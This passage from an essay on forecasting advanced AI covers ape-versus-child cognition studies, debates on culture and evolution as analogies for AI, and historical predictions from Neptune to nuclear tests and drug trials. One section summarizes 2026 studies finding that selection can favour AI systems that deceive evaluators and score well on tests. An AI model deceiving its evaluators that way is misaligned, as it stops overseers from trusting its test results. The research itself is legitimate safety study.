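| Pointing to request a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |

The overall result fits the cultural prediction well, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. Apes were as good as children at requesting rewards. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about physical causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Participants could also succeed by guessing on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so it is unsafe to compare the two halves of the table directly.

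Critics object to how researchers compare children with apes. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies in which surroundings, preparation, sampling and ages differed as well as species. Some of this applies to the study by Herrmann and colleagues. A parent sat with each child, some apes worked through a mesh panel, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a human always gave the demonstrations. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies had found no sign that using a human demonstrator mattered, and that the children were shyer than the apes in the temperament test.

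Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to the apes'. Those monkeys have 1 to 3 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with the chimpanzee's 8 billion. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either neurons matter less than Herculano-Houzel thinks, or these tasks do not measure the abilities that extra neurons provide.

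If the tasks often miss real differences in ability, the equal scores of children and chimpanzees on the physical tasks are weak evidence against the general intelligence account. Suppose, with invented figures, that equal scores have a probability of 60 percent under the cultural account and 20 percent under the general intelligence account. The result would then favour the cultural account by 3 to 1. But if the tasks often miss real differences, the second probability might be 50 percent, which would lower the ratio to 1.2 to 1.

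Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, avoided many of these problems by comparing Sumatran and Bornean orangutans. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild. In zoos, where the two species live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if chances to learn from others also favour cleverer individuals, though two species can differ in many other ways. The result also makes the two sides of the dispute harder to separate, since culture and individual intelligence may have risen together.

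### From apes to forecasts

Each account of the human past suggests something different about machines. Herculano-Houzel makes no forecast about AI, so the last row shows what someone might infer by treating a computer as a kind of primate brain.

| Account | Why humans pulled ahead | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | One improvement led to others | Steady work may lead to a sudden rise at an unpredictable time |
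| Culture | Knowledge began to accumulate | No second jump, or another jump if machines share knowledge much better than people do |
| Larger primate brain | More neurons, once food supplied the energy | Ability grows with the size of the system, as fast as resources allow |

The cultural account appears to support two opposite forecasts. Yudkowsky set out the sceptical forecast himself in 2013. If most of our advantage came from crossing a single threshold, where knowledge began to accumulate, a better brain cannot cross it again. He replied that humanity could be 1 percent of the way past the threshold instead of 99 percent, because people still pass on knowledge badly. Nobody can copy a finished skill into someone else's head, as machines might. A sceptic can answer that the first 1 percent may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky points to the printing press, which came long after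 writing and seems to have brought even larger gains. He concedes that records of growth can hardly settle this.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, used human culture to argue against expecting a *sharp left turn*, a sudden leap in AI abilities that would make existing safety methods fail. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. In his view, human abilities grew suddenly because people found a way to pass on much more of what they learned. AI developers do not throw away nearly everything a system learns, so he argued that AI could not make a similar gain by fixing such a loss, and that the human leap gives no reason to expect one in AI.

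Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, replied that animals had ways around this problem long before humans did. They teach and imitate, and in two regions of a monkey's cortex about 10 percent of the neurons respond both when the monkey moves its hand and when it watches another do so. Kulveit found it odd that other species did not learn more from their parents if doing so was so valuable. Pope answered that animals already learned as much as they could in these ways, so each generation got a fixed head start, whereas human culture keeps growing.

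Kulveit gives a toy example of a different cause. In it, an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, can cast a spell that makes it 50 percent fitter. Its species might have been able to learn and pass on such a string for a million years but gained nothing until one member stumbled on it. The jump would then come from the content of culture, and machines might stumble on something similar. Kulveit argues only that nobody knows enough to rule this out, so Pope cannot dismiss the evidence from evolution.

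He also urges caution about the experiments on children, because humans have evolved alongside culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, and their talent for copying may be a result of culture rather than what started it. Similarly, we should not conclude from the harmlessness of chihuahuas that their wolf ancestors were unusually harmless.

### Does natural selection predict what AI will want?

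Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure this with *inclusive genetic fitness*, which also counts copies passed on through relatives. Yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone tries to maximise the number of copies of their genes. In his post *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training a system very hard on an exact goal does not make it pursue that goal, especially in new circumstances. He says this is what happened in human evolution, "the only case we know about".

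Pope objected that comparing AI training to evolution skips a step. Evolution selected genes, the genes set up a learning process and a system of rewards, and people then learned their values from experience. AI training directly changes the network that does the thinking, so Pope thinks it resembles a person's learning much more than it resembles evolution. Researchers can also study billions of human lives. People usually come to value things connected with what they found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them.

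Pope added that evolution could not have produced people who valued genetic fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection can only act on traits that vary. He roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 percent of the evidence about how training shapes goals, and evolution 4 percent. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

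Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less than this suggests, because Pope also expects a gap between what training rewards and what the learner wants. He points out that most people would not press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. But he thinks a person's learned values are still fairly predictable from the rewards, and would largely survive if that person became much more powerful. Neither conclusion follows from Yudkowsky's argument.

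A reader asked Pope about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people. He agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because its brain would reward different things. The billions of human lives are therefore less varied evidence than they seem. They all come from one species with broadly similar rewards, while AI developers have to choose the rewards themselves.

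People even disagree about whether evolution failed. In the discussion under Kulveit's post, one commenter compared about 8 billion humans with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and called humanity a spectacular genetic success. Others replied that birth rates in industrialised countries are too low to maintain the population, and that evolution has no goal against which to judge success. Kulveit thinks evolution kept brains mostly in line with fitness in every species except ours. If he is right, a forecaster who counts species will find one failure, which is Yudkowsky's only case, among a very large number of successes.

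Two papers from 2026 also disagree about which features of human evolution matter. *Against Coercion* argues that AI systems might come to share human morality if they develop in a relevantly similar way, in a society where cooperation benefits everyone. They could absorb moral habits from human writing or discover that cooperation is rational. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that current systems, unlike humans, have no inner drive to keep themselves going, and so have preferences acquired from training but no values of their own.

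*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) applies evolutionary theory to a series of AI systems instead of a single training run. Each system designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each design receives. Because these designs are deliberate, unlike random biological mutations, Harris replaces the usual random walk with a branching tree of possible designs. Under certain conditions, the process concentrates on the fittest designs it can reach. If fooling human evaluators earns a system more resources than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception. Judging systems by purely objective criteria could reduce the risk of deception.

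*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry using simulations. Most of the strategies it tested ended with deceptive models that scored well on tests. Only combining better evaluators with tests that kept changing improved all three of its measures, including the share of deceptive beliefs. Both works make their assumptions explicit, which is an advantage over a bare analogy with humans. But they show what happens if deception is rewarded, and researchers still need to find out how often real training rewards it.

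### More evidence from the same event

Human intelligence evolved once, but any detailed account of it includes claims about smaller events that happened many times. Researchers have given all or part of the task battery to ten more primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. With enough species, they could check whether scores rise with the number of cortical neurons or with opportunities to learn from others. Scores may rise with both, since *The lemur baseline* points out that the main explanations for large primate brains are not mutually exclusive.

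Another test would be to follow children and apes for years in matched conditions. If the cultural account is right, the gap in physical skills should open mostly as children learn from adults. If brain growth matters more, the gap should open at a similar age even among children who are taught very differently.

If cooking provided the energy for larger brains, people should have controlled fire before their brains grew much, and archaeologists can test that order. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* argues against a link between cooking and brain growth, and finds little consensus on what did cause the growth. A commenter under Kulveit's post notes that farming began independently in six places. Historians could check how often trade records and writing followed, which would test part of Yudkowsky's cascade on six cases instead of one.

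Nobody can rerun human evolution with smaller brains or without language, but AI developers can change one factor at a time. They can train larger networks on the same data, allow some systems to pass on what they learn, or vary the rewards and see what goals result. These experiments would do little to explain why chimpanzees never reached the Moon, but they would test the forecasts about AI without relying on the comparison with human evolution.

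## How have theories fared when applied to things never tried before?

In 2008 Yudkowsky could not name a case in which loose causal reasoning had predicted better than extending a trend. Stricter theories have a much longer record, because scientists and engineers have often had to rely on them before anyone could try the thing itself. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used Newton's theory of gravity to predict an unseen planet from irregularities in a known planet's orbit. Observers found the first, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, turned out not to exist.

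### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity. Either the law was slightly wrong that far from the Sun, or an unseen body was pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, assumed the law was right and used the drift to calculate where the body should be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky with a telescope in Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

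Le Verrier overestimated Neptune's distance and mass. He guessed the distance using a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets, and his orbit put Neptune on average 36 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, when the true figure is 30. His estimate of its mass was about twice the true value. He still got the direction right because a heavier planet farther away pulls on Uranus in much the same way as a lighter, nearer one.

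Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that the pull of the known planets left about 38 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and later astronomers raised the figure to 43. He proposed that an unseen planet, or a ring of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during eclipses for decades and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

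For planets, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's mostly where gravity is strong. It adds 43 arcseconds per century to Mercury's movement but only about 0.002 to that of Uranus, which was too little for anyone to notice. Newton's law was therefore safe to use in the unexplored region beyond Uranus but not for Mercury, which people had watched since antiquity. A forecaster who judged by familiarity would have wrongly trusted the law more for Mercury. Its accuracy depended on the strength of gravity, and people working with Newton's theory had little reason to single that out.

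### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller warned other physicists planning the atomic bomb that an explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the air around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the best-known version of the argument against it in August 1946, a year after the first test. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a site on the history of the bomb, the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

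The calculation compares how fast very hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as X-rays. Electrons emit the X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, nuclei react whenever they touch, and each reaction releases the most energy it could.

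Even then, the loss was always greater than the gain. The ratio of loss to gain was smallest, about 1.6, at a little over 100 billion degrees. There was also a second, much larger safety margin. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. To heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 100 billion degrees, about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material would have to split completely. The first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

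In the early 1950s, physicists at the Oak Ridge laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion and found that it happens less readily than the 1946 calculation assumed. In 1979, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if the water had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

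These checks are better evidence for the theory than our survival is. The Oak Ridge measurements could have contradicted the theory, but if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record it, as a commenter on Nuclear Secrecy Blog pointed out. The same selection effect makes it hard to learn from the evolution of human intelligence.

The 1946 paper ended by allowing that "some other less simple mode of burning" might exist, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The physicists had tried hard to think of every reaction, but they missed the one in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. That reaction had no bearing on whether the atmosphere would ignite, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air.

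### How large an explosion?

The scientists at Los Alamos did much worse at predicting the size of the first explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, they planned for a yield of 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT, and six days before the test they put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. Private bets varied even more. According to Carr's *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Norman Ramsey supposedly bet on zero. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reputedly picked 200 tons, and Teller picked about 45,000.

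In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) measured chemical traces in the glass that the explosion made from desert soil, and estimated the yield at 24,800 tons of TNT, give or take 2,000. The "most probable" figure was about a sixth of that. The physicist I. I. Rabi won the betting pool with 18,000 tons, which he chose because he entered late and all the low numbers were taken.

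For the ignition calculation, physicists only had to determine which of two rates was larger, and they had plenty of room for error. To predict the yield, they needed an accurate number, which depended on how evenly explosives could squeeze a ball of plutonium. Two days before Trinity, a trial without plutonium seemed to show that the squeeze would be too weak for a chain reaction. Bethe then reanalyzed the data and concluded that the bomb would probably work.

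Los Alamos also built a simpler bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another. Carr explains that the staff tested every component but never the whole weapon before the Air Force dropped it on Hiroshima. They had expected a yield of probably around 15,000 tons, according to Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2020), and later estimates of the actual yield are close to that. Most of the scientists refused to send the plutonium bomb into combat without first testing the whole weapon. The test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, wrote of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device.

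A third design shows that a small change can make a familiar arrangement fail. Los Alamos had first planned to use the same kind of gun for plutonium. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's experiments showed that the plutonium contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose nuclei split spontaneously, so the bomb would have gone off before its two pieces came together. The laboratory found the problem in time because Segrè tested the metal.

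After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer estimated a chance of about 12 percent that the first plutonium bomb used in combat would perform below its best. He gave no figure for the chance that a component would malfunction, so the 12 percent covered only the kinds of failure he knew how to calculate.

### The lithium that was not inert

On 1 March 1954, nine years after Trinity, American weapon designers tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had missed a reaction that added to the yield. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

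The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium fuses readily with the deuterium. The rest of the lithium was mostly lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb made far more tritium than the designers had allowed for.

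A bomb with the same basic two-stage design had already yielded about 10 megatons in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, without lithium. As with the plutonium gun, the trouble came from a new material in a design that people thought they understood. Surprises could also make a bomb weaker, as with Castle Koon, another bomb in the 1954 series, which yielded about a tenth of the megaton its designers expected.

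The designers of Bravo relied on their best guess about how lithium-7 would behave, whereas the people who worried about igniting the atmosphere had assumed the worst case. Anyone deciding how far away to keep ships and islanders should have asked what would happen if all the lithium reacted, but they would first have had to recognize that the guess about lithium-7 could be wrong.

### Seventeen climate projections

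Climate science has a longer record, because researchers have published projections of global temperature for more than fifty years. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming to within the margin of error.

A climate projection can be wrong because the modellers misunderstood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because they misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues looked at warming relative to the change in *forcing*, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences.

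Suppose, with invented figures, that a model projects 0.6 degrees of warming because its makers expect forcing to rise by 1.5 watts per square metre. Forcing then rises by only 1 watt, and the temperature by 0.4 degrees. The projected warming was 50 percent too high because the makers guessed emissions wrong. The physics was still right, since the model and the real planet both warmed by 0.4 degrees per watt. When Hausfather and colleagues scored the projections by warming per watt, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

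James Hansen's 1988 climate projections are one example. His middle scenario warmed too quickly, largely because he expected more methane and more of the industrial gases called CFCs to build up in the atmosphere than actually did. Governments had agreed to cut CFCs only the year before. His model was much more accurate about how much warming a given forcing, or change in the Earth's energy balance, would produce.

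Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the laboratory long before anyone built a climate model, and weather forecasters used many of the equations in those models every day. But nobody had watched the whole planet respond to so much added carbon dioxide. The earliest projections are the most impressive, because global temperature had hardly risen since the 1940s and extending that trend would have suggested little change. This is close to the kind of case Yudkowsky was looking for in 2008, except that he wanted an example of looser reasoning and the modellers calculated from well-tested physics.

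Fourteen out of 17 is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share most of their physics and so are not 17 independent tests. Average global temperature is also much easier to project than rainfall in a particular country.

### Familiar parts in new surroundings

| Case | What people had tested | What was new | How the prediction turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Newton's law on the known planets | An unseen planet, where gravity is weaker | Right direction, wrong distance and mass |
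| Vulcan | The same law | A small drift where gravity is stronger | No such planet |
| Burning atmosphere | How hot electrons lose energy | Fusion of nitrogen, which nobody had measured | Correct, with a wide margin |
| Uranium gun bomb | Every component | The whole weapon | About as expected |
| Plutonium gun bomb | The gun arrangement | Plutonium with an unstable isotope | Unworkable |
| Trinity | Components, and a trial without plutonium | Compressing real plutonium | It worked, with six times the yield |
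| Castle Bravo | The two-stage design | Solid lithium fuel | Two and a half times the yield |
| Climate | The physics of gases, heat and moving air | Much more carbon dioxide | 14 of 17 correct, given the forcing |

We can't reliably tell in advance whether a theory will hold in a new case by asking whether the case only rearranges familiar parts. The uranium bomb and the climate projections fit that description, and theory worked well for both. Vulcan, the plutonium gun and Castle Bravo seemed to fit it too, until people discovered that a familiar part behaved differently in its new surroundings.

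A more useful question is whether anyone has tested each part under the conditions it will meet in the new case. Physicists could do this for plutonium before building the bomb, and they could have done it for lithium-7. Le Verrier could not test gravity near the Sun separately, because Mercury itself was the best available test. When no such test is possible, a forecaster can still check whether the conclusion holds under the worst plausible values, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did. This works well only if the list of processes is complete enough and the forecaster knows whether higher or lower values are more dangerous.

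### What happens to nine drugs in ten

These cases are all famous, and historians are more likely to write about a theory that led to the discovery of a planet than about one that failed. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often such theories succeed. We can estimate this for medical theories, because companies have to register and run trials in people before they can sell a drug.

A company that begins human trials of a drug usually relies on a causal theory, for example that blocking a certain protein will relieve a certain disease. By then, experiments on cells and animals have normally supported the theory. Only about 10 percent of clinical programmes end in approval, according to *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024).

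A drug can fail even when the theory about the disease was right, for example because it damages the liver or because the company decides it would not make enough money. The share of theories that were wrong about the disease is therefore probably below 90 percent. But these theories had already done better than the many that companies drop before testing them in people.

Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes supported by human genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. This evidence comes from people born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they get a disease unusually often or unusually rarely, that roughly indicates what a drug with the same effect on the protein would do. The advantage was larger where researchers could be more confident that they had identified the right gene, but it hardly depended on how strongly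 the variant affected the disease.

About 7 percent of the drug target and disease combinations in the data had genetic support. If the same share applies to all programmes and 10 percent of programmes succeed overall, the success rate is roughly 9 percent without genetic support and 23 percent with it. Even theories supported by human genetic evidence would therefore fail about three times in four.

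The 10 percent doesn't apply to every untested theory. A new bridge is much more likely to work than a new drug, because engineers choose parts that behave predictably and try to stop them from interfering with each other. A drug enters a body that nobody designed, where other processes may cancel its effect.

AI lies somewhere between the two, depending on the claim. Developers build the hardware and write the training procedure, but they do not specify what a network learns, so a theory that some change in training will produce honest behaviour looks more like a theory about a drug. Developers can quickly test such a change on a small system first, but no one can run a small trial of how highly capable AI would affect the world economy.

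The comparison between drugs with and without genetic support may apply to AI better than the success rate does. Genetic evidence comes from people, whom the drugs are meant to treat, and it helped even though most of the theories behind these drugs already had support from cells and animals. The equivalent for a theory about AI would be evidence from AI systems themselves.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

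Forecasts of technology several decades ahead would be a closer match, but there are few good records of them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged about half of the forecasts correct overall, and about 80 percent of those on computers and communications.

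Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to steady, long-lasting trends in cost and capability. The most successful part of the record therefore supports extrapolating trends, but hardly tests theories about things with no precedent. Even this unusually tidy list is hard to score. One forecast was for some control of the weather or climate, and a generous judge could count cloud seeding as fulfilling it. "Very likely" also doesn't specify a probability. If half the forecasts came true, forecasters who meant 90 percent did badly, but those who meant 60 percent did not do much worse than they expected.

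The wording of famous forecasts also changes as people repeat them. For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced early predictions about AI to their sources. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Whether the early researchers seem foolish or just optimistic depends partly on how one counts such cases.

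The forecasts that survive are not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of those in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists in the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. If the futurists all relied on the same mistaken theory, an analyst who scored them separately would count one mistake many times.

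## How much weight can a theory earn before it is tested?

Drug trials show roughly how often theories of one kind succeed, but a forecaster usually has to judge a particular theory that nobody has tested. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such a theory had not yet earned any weight. He regarded every scientific theory as a conjecture that gains standing, which he called *corroboration*, only by surviving tests that could have refuted it. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implies that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the Sun. Astronomers looked for the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and finding none would have counted heavily against the theory.

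A theory earns more weight by passing a test it was more likely to fail. "It will either rain tomorrow or stay dry" earns none, because it can't turn out false. When Ngo asked what new predictions expected utility theory had made, he was asking for something close to corroboration.

Popper's standard suits a scientist who can wait for the test, but many decisions about a new technology must be made before the test. The standard also seems to treat very unequal theories alike. Before anyone had flown to the Moon, neither the rocket's computed path nor a horoscope for its crew had passed a test on a Moon flight. Popper could answer that the mechanics behind the path had passed many severe tests elsewhere. That is true, but we still need to know how strongly those tests support a theory when it is applied to a new case.

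### Support without a direct test

Bayesians count anything that makes a theory more probable as support for it, even if it isn't a test of the theory's own predictions.

Simplicity may give an untested theory some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements. Scientists normally choose a simple curve, and one good reason is that simple theories tend to rule out more. Suppose one theory allows ten results of an experiment, another allows those ten and ninety more, and each treats its allowed results as equally likely. If one of the ten occurs, it favours the narrower theory by 10 to 1. But a theory gains this advantage only by fitting results people already have. Newton's law of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and fitted almost every observation, yet it did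 not fully account for Mercury's orbit.

A theory can also gain support from a broader one. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can deserve different degrees of belief if only one of them follows from a general theory that other evidence supports. The predicted path of the first moon rocket followed from mechanics, so every comet that had returned on schedule was evidence for that prediction. This support weakens as a forecast depends on more parts behaving as before. If there are five parts, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is only 77 percent. That figure doesn't account for the chance that the parts interact unexpectedly.

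The method that produced the theory may have a record too. If it has solved eight problems out of ten, a forecaster might start by giving its next solution an 80 percent chance of being right. But she has to choose a reference class again, this time for theories. A theory that uses human evolution to predict AI could count as evolutionary biology, which has a good record, or as long-range technology forecasting, which has a mixed one.

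Historical scientists rely on another kind of support, the traces that past events leave. Nobody can rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, but in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that this doesn't make research on the past inferior to experiments. She bases her case on an asymmetry in time, which *When Glaciers Prophesy* illustrates with a baseball. Throwing the ball towards a window doesn't guarantee that the window will break, but if it does, plenty of traces will show what happened.

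Historical scientists therefore propose several explanations and look for a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. Cleland calls such a trace a "smoking gun" in an essay for the education centre SERC (2012). For the dinosaurs' extinction, geologists found a thin layer of rock rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, and later a huge crater of the right age in Mexico.

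Traces can disappear, however, and *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* argues that scientists who study the past are left with several workable theories more often than experimenters are. The asymmetry between past and future is a bigger problem for a forecaster, because a future event has left no traces and she can observe only what comes before it. Fossils and stone tools may show how human intelligence arose, but she still needs another argument to apply that evidence to machines.

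### When nobody can find a rival

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes its distinctive predictions at energies far beyond the reach of any present accelerator. Some physicists trust it anyway, partly because, despite long effort, no one has found another theory that does the same job. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out to prove that failure to find an alternative can support a theory.

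They begin with a number that nobody knows, which is how many rival theories would meet the same requirements and fit the same data but make different predictions. They then make five assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. For someone who already knew the number of rivals, scientists' failure to find one would not change the probability that the theory is right.
2. The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists working on it.
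3. Having more rivals never makes a failure to find one more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. Having more rivals never makes it more likely that the theory in hand is right.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the larger number makes a difference, so that scientists are less likely to fail and their theory is less likely to be right.

"Right" here means that the theory agrees with all observations, past and future. The proof has two steps: failing to find a rival makes it more probable that there are few rivals, and having few rivals makes the theory more likely to be right. Dawid and colleagues show that this holds even for a sceptic who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as the sceptic isn't certain of it.

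The theorem does not fix the size of the rise, and a small example shows how much it can vary. Suppose there are either no rivals or many, with even chances. The theory has a 90 percent chance of being right if there are none and a 10 percent chance if there are many, so it starts at 50 percent. If there are no rivals, scientists are certain to find none. If there are many, they will miss them all 20 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. (All these figures are invented.)

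| Difficulty of the problem | Chance the theory is right, before the search | After a search that finds no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be easy | 50% | 77% |
| Easy or hard, with even chances | 50% | 62% |
| Known to be hard | 50% | 52% |

In the middle row, the failed search also raises the chance that the problem is hard from 50 to 61 percent. It is therefore about as much evidence that the problem is too hard for the scientists as that their theory is right. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the failure may support the problem being too hard more strongly than it supports the theory.

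They suggest settling the matter by looking at how similar theories have done. If theories from the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, those theories probably had few rivals, and this one may have few too. Particle physicists were confident about the Higgs mechanism, which explains why some particles have mass, for decades before experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. They thought nothing else could account for the data, but they trusted only the general mechanism, not any of its detailed versions.

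Critics doubt that the argument can raise confidence in a theory by much. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that it cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already accept support from outside a theory's own subject. Tushar Menon argues that the rise is large only for someone who starts with strangely tailored beliefs about the number of rival theories. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the beliefs needed are plausible in a field that has already had successes.

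That reply is reasonable for particle physics, but it gives little support to theories about advanced AI. The field has no comparable run of confirmed theories about machines more capable than people, and rival theories are easy to find. For example, cascades, culture and larger primate brains could each explain why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned that a hypothesis may fit all the known facts while "probably a thousand more" that our minds cannot conceive would fit them equally well. The physicist Pierre Duhem later asked whether light had to be either a stream of projectiles or a wave in some medium just because those were the theories people had, and physicists now think it is neither.

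The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories. Aristotle's account of motion gave way to Descartes', then to Newton's and then to Einstein's. Stanford argues that the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet imagined. Similarly, Charles Darwin thought that the features of a parent's body directly caused the same features in its offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might cause both. Stanford concludes that we are probably missing serious rivals to our own best theories as well.

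Philip Kitcher, like some other philosophers, says he will consider whether a rival explanation threatens his confidence in a theory once somebody produces one. This is a fair rule for a scientist choosing what to work on, but it doesn't help a forecaster, whose prediction can turn out wrong before anyone thinks of the better theory.

Others question Stanford's historical evidence. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, discusses the objection that Stanford's detailed cases concern three men, Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, within about 25 years, that other scientists soon thought of what each had overlooked, and that modern science has far more people looking. Ruhmkorff adds that the sample is biased because it contains only theories that scientists later gave up, which would naturally have had better rivals. Theories that have lasted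 are missing because nobody can show that a theory has no unknown rivals. He compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to confirm that a place has none.

Mizrahi argues that Stanford's reasoning undermines itself, since philosophers have presumably also failed to think of serious objections to Stanford's view. Magnus defends Stanford's argument in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science* (2009), holding that it reveals something deep about where science falls short.

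A forecaster doesn't need to settle all of this, because she can use a false theory if it predicts well enough. Engineers still plan space flights with Newton's mechanics. An unknown rival matters to her only if it predicts something different in the case she cares about, as Einstein's theory did for Mercury. She can also use the objection about numbers of people to compare theories. If many people have spent decades trying to replace a theory, that theory is less likely to have a serious unknown rival than one that only a few people have developed or examined.

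### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an excellent theory can lead to a bad forecast if it is applied wrongly. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examine what this means for very small risks. They point out that the probability a report gives for a disaster is really the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound.

Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways, with a sound argument or with an unsound one. The probability of the first is the chance that the argument is sound multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, and the second works in the same way. Adding them gives

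P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

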